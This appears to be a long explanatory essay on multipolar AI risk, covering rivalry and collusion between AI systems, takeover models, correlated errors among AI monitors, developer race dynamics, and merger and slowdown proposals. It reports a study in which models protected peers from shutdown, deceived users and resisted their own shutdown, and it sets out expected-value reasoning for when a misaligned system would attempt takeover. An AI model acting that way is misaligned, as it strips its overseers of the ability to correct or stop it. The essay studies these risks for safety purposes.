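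More checkers also produce more false alarms. If each of twenty independent systems reports a plot in 5 percent of cases where none exists, at least one will raise a false alarm in 64 percent of those cases. The systems would need to back up their accusations with evidence that people can check themselves.

Rivalry between AI systems might also give people some bargaining power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare people to small states, which can influence larger ones by joining coalitions. A weak partner can even be the most attractive one. Suppose system A has 45 percent of all power, system B has 35 percent and people have 20 percent, so that any two of them can defeat the third. If partners share the gains in proportion to their power, A gets 56 percent of the total by joining B and 69 percent by joining people. B gets 44 percent by joining A and 64 percent by joining people, so both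 systems would choose people. People lose this advantage if they are too weak to affect who wins, or if an AI system has no reason to trust their promises.

A rival can also deter a takeover by making it more likely to fail. In Saklakov's model, an AI system receives the same reward in every period it keeps running, and values each period's reward 1 percent less than the one before. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period, staying under their control is worth about 50 periods' reward. A takeover removes that risk and is worth 99 periods' reward, minus whatever the system gives up to carry it out. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure left the system with no further reward, the system would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to try, even if it gave up nothing to make the attempt. Strong rivals might keep its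 chances below that.

But rivals can also make waiting more dangerous. If one of them might get rid of the system first, and this raises its risk of being shut down from 1 to 5 percent a period, staying peaceful is worth only about 17 periods' reward. A 17 percent chance of success is then enough to justify an attempt. Saklakov informally describes the possibility that one misaligned system might move against people early to get ahead of another. Whether rivals prevent a takeover or provoke one depends on whether they add more to the risk of attempting it or to the risk of waiting.

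### Deals at people's expense

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that people can't make themselves safe by creating many equally capable superintelligences with different goals, because the AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. Even AIs that want different things have a reason to make a deal if they can all do better by cooperating than by fighting and each can predict what the others will do. People couldn't take part because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to know whose promises to believe.

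Two AI systems with unrelated goals might cooperate against people. If each expects people to shut it down eventually, both might prefer to get rid of people and accept an even chance of controlling what is left, since each would otherwise expect to have no chance.

The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to Yudkowsky and to *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute that expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. It points out that AIs might check one another and still treat people as an unchecked government would. Similarly, the European powers of the late nineteenth century restrained one another in Europe while they divided up most of Africa.

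Drexler rejected Yudkowsky's argument because it assumes unified agents with long-term goals. He thinks people can build very capable AI without them. In his 2019 report, he argues that a system whose task is limited in scope and time gains nothing from acquiring power. In later posts, he proposes "role architectures", which combine many AI systems with different jobs into one powerful problem-solver. These systems have no long-term goals that would give them a reason to share a plan, so nobody needs to persuade them to betray one.

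This is a good reason to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but it depends on someone deciding what each system knows, does and can communicate. That is much easier inside one organisation than between several. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the use of AI agents into three settings: a single organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the last setting, failures between agents can fall outside any single organisation's controls.

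Drexler's method therefore suits a careful laboratory that runs many different systems, even one with no rivals. Having many developers doesn't produce the same conditions, because their agents would meet mostly on the open internet, and customers increasingly want agents that pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. Such agents are closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. But his argument depends on AI systems predicting one another reliably, and nobody has shown that they will be able to do this before they become dangerous in other ways.

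Allison Duettmann, of the Foresight Institute, defends multipolar AI more cautiously. She argues that people know its dangers well but have paid much less attention to the dangers of putting one organisation in charge, so they may be rejecting the less dangerous option. She doesn't claim that multipolar AI is certain to be safer or more likely than a single dominant AI. *Gaming the Future*, which she co-wrote, offers a positive picture of it. The book's chapter on AI, published by the Foresight Institute as *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it coordinates the intelligence of everyone in it, and suggests that AIs could join as new participants.

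One of Duettmann's technical models is seL4, the core of an operating system. Each program running on it can use only memory it has explicit permission to use, and seL4's developers have proved mathematically that this isolation holds. An attacker who breaks into one program therefore doesn't gain access to the others. Duettmann would like AI systems to have similarly narrow permissions. This would limit the damage one faulty system could do, but it wouldn't stop two systems from using their legitimate permissions to make a harmful deal. The theory of gradual disempowerment also challenges the picture of AIs joining civilisation, because it predicts that civilisation will stop needing people.

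### Conflict and defence

If the systems don't make a deal, they may fight, and the fighting could harm people even if no one intends it to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. They also accept that if such wars were common enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a single AI being aligned.

Suppose a single winning superintelligence would give people a 10 percent chance of survival, while a world with several would be safe except for a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. In the world with several, people would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century, and their chance of survival would take about 229 years to fall to 10 percent. But if a single winner had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the world with several would become the worse choice after about 11 years. A lasting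 peace would change the calculation, but misaligned systems might reach one by dividing people's property among themselves.

An aligned system might also be unable to protect people without taking over. In a short forum post, Michael Thiessen considers an AI that defends a home. It can't wait to respond until another AI has cut off the power or destroyed its chips, so it has to watch, and to some extent control, a very large part of the outside world. An AI that did this for everyone would be close to a world government, and people would again depend on one system being aligned. The example assumes that attack is much easier than defence, which current evidence on computer security only partly supports.

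### Whether rival developers' models fail together

Nobody can yet measure whether the goals of advanced AI systems are correlated, but researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter directly when one model checks another's work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

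Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. But the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design, so models seem to become more alike as they improve. In one unusual case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them. These two models would have been very poor independent checks on each other.

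Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how related those errors are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even two strangers may choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models in the sample to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. It still finds that differences in how two models generate their answers help predict how often they fail together.

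Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy as well. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

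They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a small model from its own family as 71 percent correct and a better model from Meta as 67 percent correct. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness. It occurs because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as right.

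This makes unanimous agreement hard to interpret. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several AI checkers share a blind spot, their failure looks like success, because they all approve the work with confidence. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of sabotage attempts and their misses are independent, all three will miss one attempt in a thousand. If a common cause makes their misses correlate at 0.5, as in the simple model above, all three will miss about one in twenty.

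*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends the finding beyond exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each made predictions on 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The average of *n* forecasts with correlation ρ is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. At a human correlation of 0.2, three would be worth about 2.1.

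*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, compared with 0.74 in the forecasting study. These were the two best models tested, which is evidence against the idea that better models always fail alike. A group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. With only 62 tasks, though, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The two studies also measured different kinds of error, and how independent two models are seems to depend heavily on the task.

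### Why correlations between pairs aren't enough

A plot stays hidden only if every checker misses it, and correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens. Suppose three checkers each fail half the time and no two of them have correlated failures. If all three are fully independent, they fail together 12.5 percent of the time. But they fail together 25 percent of the time if either exactly one fails or all three do, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. They never all fail together if either none fails or exactly two do, again with four equally likely outcomes.

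*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures joint failure directly. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and mistakes in the answer key could account for a few of the 17. Joint failures were also common in programming, at 7.9 percent.

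Using models from different developers helped only a little. In a smaller set of 15 models, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen concludes that the benefit comes from finding models that fail on different questions, and that adding more models does little by itself. A second laboratory that trains its models the same way might therefore be a poor check on the first.

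Kim and colleagues simulated up to twenty firms that each used an AI model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, so an applicant rejected by one firm could still be chosen by another. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have been rejected by all twenty. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent were rejected by all twenty.

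### Where the similarity comes from

Because developers use much of the same data and methods, their models can pick up the same errors even if the companies have no contact. Distillation helps followers keep up, but it can also copy a rival model's mistakes directly, which makes the followers' systems less useful as checks. Goel and colleagues found some evidence that changing a model's basic architecture may not be enough to make its mistakes different. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

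None of these studies measures alignment. Two models could make identical mistakes in chemistry yet faithfully serve different companies, or make very different mistakes yet both seek power. The correlations therefore can't be put directly into the table at the start of this section. They do make it less plausible that rival systems would be aligned or misaligned independently of one another, because the shared data and methods that produce shared mistakes could also produce shared goals. Shared goals would be worse than shared mistakes, since the systems would have less to bargain over and more reason to help one another.

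The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues also cover models that are now old, and mostly use multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues add that their results don't establish cause and effect. That would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### Models that protect other models

An AI system might notice that another is misbehaving and still not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model and gave it a task that put the other at risk of shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being asked, disobeying their users and sometimes deceiving them. They did this more for peers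 that had cooperated with them, but also for some that hadn't. They also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

The researchers don't know why the models protect one another. They told Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, which is common in training text, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The explanation matters for whether AI systems would check each other. A model with a general aversion to harm might protect people too, and developers could try to teach it when a shutdown is justified. But a model that valued other AIs above people would be a poor monitor, even if it were good at spotting other AIs' mistakes.

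Gradient Institute also reports that AI agents in training and testing at frontier laboratories, each meant to work alone, have found one another and started working together without being told to. Agents don't need hostile intentions to do this, since working together is often a good way to finish a task. These cases show that developers can't assume their agents will stay separate just because they designed them to.

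These tests show that present models do not automatically report one another. They don't show that the models have a common plan, or that they would keep a bargain with each other when breaking it would serve them better. The situations were artificial, and a model that protects a peer in a short test may have no lasting goal that the peer's survival would serve. The tests also don't establish how more capable systems would behave. Better training might remove the tendency to protect peers, or it might teach systems to hide it. A superintelligence could also collude for purely strategic reasons, as Yudkowsky expects, without the sympathy for other models that present systems seem to have learned from people.

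## How competition changes the effort spent on safety

A developer can make its system more likely to be aligned by testing it longer, studying it more closely and holding it back when the results look bad. This takes time, and a developer with close rivals has less to spare. Whether several developers are safer than one therefore depends partly on how much safety work each gives up to keep pace with the others.

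### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this trade-off as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's choice matters, so a team that takes every precaution and loses does nothing to reduce the risk.

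A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ:

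s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

The formula comes from the runner-up's choice. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. Doing so is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

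Suppose *e* is 0.8. A leader with an advantage of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own level to 0.15, which would give it the same value as losing (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). A leader with an advantage of only 0.08 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. An advantage of 0.8 or more removes the risk.

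Converting these advantages into months requires knowing how much time precautions take. If developing AI with complete safety took ten months longer than developing it with none, a three-month lead would be an advantage of 0.3, and the leader's safety level would be 0.375. If it took only three months longer, the same lead would be enough for complete safety.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

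Armstrong and colleagues draw each of the *n* teams' capabilities at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The overall chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
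| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 |

With μ at 2, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in this table mainly by narrowing the gap between the leading teams. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to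 beat four others.

Greater enmity between the teams never reduces the risk of disaster. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions sharply. The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. But with two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when the teams know both capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

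This is relevant to the measurements of unreleased AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. The model of competition implies that two companies would both cut corners on safety if such figures showed they were level, and that the leader could take more care if the figures showed a wide gap. Outsiders also need this information to judge how dangerous the AI models are, a benefit the competition model leaves out.

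### Laggards who gamble

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which either can cause a disaster. Each state gradually learns more about a technology. At any time it can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

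In one of their illustrations, each attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster if a state uses its most advanced version of the technology and a 1 percent chance if it uses an older one. Suppose any attempt with the basic technology has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster, and learning is too slow to matter. The basic technology is an older version for the leader but the newest for the laggard. If both keep trying with it, the race ends in disaster about 43 percent of the time. If the laggard catches up, the basic technology becomes an older version for it too, and the figure falls to 7 percent if both use it. If the laggard gives up, the figure is also 7 percent, or less if the leader waits.

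With these numbers, the laggard gambles if it thinks the leader's victory would be more than about 77 percent as bad as a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore qualifies the earlier result. A close race is safer than an unequal one when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, but the unequal race is safer when hostility is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have a real chance.

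Stafford and colleagues also extended the model to three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when hostility or the power of the basic technology is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement. This is somewhat reassuring for an industry with a few leaders and a larger group months behind, but distillation or theft could make a laggard that had given up willing to take risks.

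Progress on safety can also increase the risk of disaster by making states more willing to use a dangerous weapon. In an example with low hostility between two states, neither uses the most capable version of the weapon if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers get that chance below 17 percent, both states use it at every stage, and the overall risk can rise. Further safety improvements then reduce the risk again. The finding concerns states choosing whether to deploy weapons, so it applies less directly to a company whose customers already use its newest model.

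### Spending a lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a long lead lets the leading developer take every precaution and still win. But in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a long lead also makes it easier for a misaligned system to disable its rivals. The developer can avoid this tradeoff by spending most of its lead on precautions before its system becomes dangerous.

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and tests its new system for five months before letting it work freely. Its nearest rival is then one month behind. With the earlier attack time of 60 days and defence time of 20, the testing reduces a winning lead to one that is too short to win. The testing makes the system less likely to be misaligned and leaves a rival able to resist if the tests missed something. However, the rival may finish its own system a month later without having tested it.

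It also matters when a leading developer uses its lead to slow down for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* lists an argument from supporters of racing that alignment research depends on having advanced systems to study and to help with the work. If so, a month of testing the dangerous system may be worth more than a month of delay a year earlier. A leader would then have reason to save its lead for that testing, although theft could erase the lead while it waited.

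A leader may also spend none of its lead on safety. In the model, the leading team has no other use for its lead, because winning by a wider margin brings no extra benefit. A real company could use the time to sell more, buy more chips or get further ahead. OpenAI led the field for about a year after it released GPT-4, but *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the company never gave its "superalignment" team the 20 percent of its computing power that it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. This is a reason not to assume that a leader will use its lead for safety, though one company's record doesn't show how leaders usually behave.

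### Commitments that depend on rivals

Nobody has measured how much competition changes safety work overall. That would require data on how much time and computing power each company spends on safety as its lead changes for reasons unrelated to its safety work. Companies don't publish such figures, and every leading developer has competitors, so there is no uncontested one to compare them with. Outsiders mostly see written policies and a few expensive decisions, each of which has several possible causes.

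In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* a new provision in its safety policy, under which it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* explains that such a release could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

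Under its own conditions for using the provision, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. This last condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision at the time.

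The reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model helps people build weapons, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm because those people can use the rival's model. But one company's system can escape whether or not another's has. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of escaping and OpenAI's has an independent 1 percent chance, so the chance that at least one escapes is 10.9 percent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and its system's chance of escaping rose to 5 percent, the chance that at least one escapes would rise to 14.5 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met.

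Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral safety promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptably low. Under the original 2023 policy, this meant pausing if the measures weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

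Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who, speaking to TIME, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

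When it announced the change in policy, Anthropic (2026) cited not only competition but also a political climate hostile to regulation, and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It added that some of the strictest measures might be impossible for any company alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently unachievable. A company with no rivals would still have faced the ambiguous tests and the security problem, so competition can't fully explain the change.

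Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. This resembles the leader's behavior in *Racing to the Precipice*. If all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against developers with weak or unknown safeguards, where the theoretical models predict the most corner-cutting. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

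### When holding back alone makes things worse

Would a unilateral promise really make the world less safe? Armstrong and colleagues don't consider promises, but their formula allows a rough check. Suppose the most capable team commits publicly to total safety. A runner-up facing no one else then needs to cut its own precautions by only slightly more than Δ to win. With enmity at 0.8, the chances of disaster are:

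| Race | Leader adjusts to its rivals | Leader commits to total safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, leader ahead by 0.6 | 25% | 60% |
| Two teams, leader ahead by 0.08 | 90% | 8% |
| Three teams, leader ahead by 0.08, second ahead of third by 0.02 | 90% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's argument holds in the first race, where the promise lets a much weaker team win, but only by taking large risks. It fails in the second, where the rival can win while staying almost completely safe, and even the team that made the promise is better off despite losing. The argument holds again in the third race, where the promise doesn't help because the other two teams still compete with each other. This third case is the most realistic, with at least three companies near the frontier in late 2026. It also shows that whether one developer's restraint does any good can depend on how many developers there are.

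The calculation assumes that rivals believe the promise and cut only as many corners as they need to. It also leaves out the possibility that rivals will copy a careful company, which may make them safer than the model predicts. Setting an example was part of Anthropic's original purpose, and the company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first, in 2023.

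*Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that supporters of racing underrate its catastrophic risks. If those risks made the outcome when both race worth less than 0 to each side, a developer would do better to stop even if it expected its rival to continue. The dispute is therefore partly about whether losing is worse than a high chance of disaster, a comparison measured by enmity in the race models.

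### Where competition rewards safety

OpenAI made large sacrifices for safety during a close race in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

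OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If progress were proportional to computing power, a company with a fixed supply of chips would make ten months' progress in a year. A two-month loss is large when the leading companies are about level, though the actual loss is probably smaller because progress also depends on ideas. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

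The company paused despite competition, but it did so after an incident and an alarming test result. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how careful the company would have been without those events, or without rivals.

In October, Moonshot gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to limit misuse, removing hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. This roughly doubled its failure rate on the test. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called the company's account of how it measured and reduced this ability unusually frank for a product launch.

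Moonshot's sacrifice was real but limited. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 percent, and most customers don't choose a model for its hacking ability. Moonshot also had a special reason to act before release, because a developer can't recall published weights. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) places the decision in the context of growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks, so public concern may have influenced it as much as the market did.

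Customers can give developers a more regular reason to be careful. A reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. In that case, precautions could raise a team's score instead of lowering it. Suppose a business gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month and each serious mistake costs $10,000. Cutting the rate of such mistakes from 1 percent to 0.1 percent saves the business $90,000 a month, and the developer can charge for much of that. If courts make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, developers also have a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

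Both incentives are weakest for loss of control. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a $1 billion accident better than a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed the company's assets. Customers reward only the reliability they can observe. A misaligned system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would look to them like an excellent product, and they would see no benefit from the six months a developer spent ruling out that possibility.

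## Proposals to merge, multiply or slow the leading projects

If competition makes developers less careful, a government could merge the leading projects, help more projects reach the frontier, or make the existing ones slow down together. Each change would make some routes to loss of control less likely and others more likely.

### One Western project

A merger would end the race between the companies that joined it, but it would also remove the rivals best placed to notice a mistake. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

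Merging the projects would stop the companies from racing each other, but Forethought thinks this may matter less than it seems, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have some reasons to be careful that a monopoly lacks, since they can gain by finding faults in each other's systems or by publishing safety research that makes them look more responsible.

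Merging the American projects could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold America back by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way of beating China would also find it harder to pause. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* faced this problem when it voted to continue because of a Chinese rival, which an American merger would not have removed.

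A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which would try harder to steal the model weights.

Forethought's main concern about a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor of similar skill, people inside the project could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell access to its best systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards such as a board with binding authority, and checkpoints at which the project must show that going further is safe. Forethought doubts that rules of this kind would survive once the project was very powerful. Companies with competitors have to sell access to stay in business, but a single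 project would do so only while the policy lasted.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but probably bad because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

A merger reduces the risk that a careless domestic rival sets the pace. But it increases the risk of losing control through a single dominant laboratory, because preventing that would depend on one group of people noticing one training failure.

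### How much the risk of takeover matters

A Forethought paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, but says it hasn't modelled how that risk trades off against the concentration of power. One objection is that this gives AI takeover too little weight, because a dictator needs an AI that obeys. If a misaligned system takes over, it hardly matters who controlled it beforehand.

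Suppose a merger cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth. Suppose it also raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5 to 10 percent in the futures where people keep control of AI, and that a dictatorship would be as bad as a takeover. If the risk of takeover without a merger is 10 percent, merging lowers the chance of avoiding both disasters from 85.5 to 82.8 percent. If the risk is 50 percent, merging raises that chance from 47.5 to 54 percent. The merger is the better choice if the risk of takeover without it is above about 22 percent.

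Someone who thinks takeover is likely could therefore accept most of Forethought's analysis and still want a merger. Another argument for merging is that every extra project is another chance to build a misaligned system, as Veld acknowledged. But both arguments hold only if a merger would reduce the risk of takeover, and Forethought doubts that it would, mainly because of how China might react.

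Some of the benefits might be available without a full merger. Forethought suggests that one central project could do the main training and safety testing, then share its models with several companies that adapt and sell them. It also suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rates, it rises about 13.5-fold a year, so a factor of ten is about 11 months of ordinary progress. In the earlier example of a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, this rule would hold the gap to 11 months of progress instead of 30. It would also give thieves more places from which to steal weights nearly as good as the best.

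Countries could also merge their efforts to create another competitor. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power and build frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries, but acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

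### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for having more developers is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan has "multiple companies across multiple countries" approaching superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret.

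In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains how the slowdown would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then track down the existing chips, an expected 98.5 percent of them, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

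The plan doesn't stop AI altogether because a ban probably wouldn't last. Arms-control treaties tend to break down, better chips would make secret projects easier, and somebody could be using the missing 1.5 percent. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

More companies reach the frontier mainly because the plan makes nearly all AI research public. *AI 2040 transparency plan* favours a version in which companies keep model weights and some training data secret but publish their algorithms, code and experiments. Anyone can buy computing time in the research data centres and test unfinished models. Trailing companies can copy the leader's methods, and the slowdown gives them time to do it.

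The paper argues that this also weakens the incentive to race. Many researchers think models are safer when they reason in readable language, but each company has a reason to look for more efficient reasoning that people can't read. If every rival could see and copy the result at once, the search would bring little advantage. The argument is convincing for algorithms but weaker for chips, customers and data, which would still give some companies an edge.

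According to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's nearer-term policies also include a limit on the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer the public. This would prevent an important step in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself for months. Outsiders would see roughly what the leader has, and trailing companies could learn from it.

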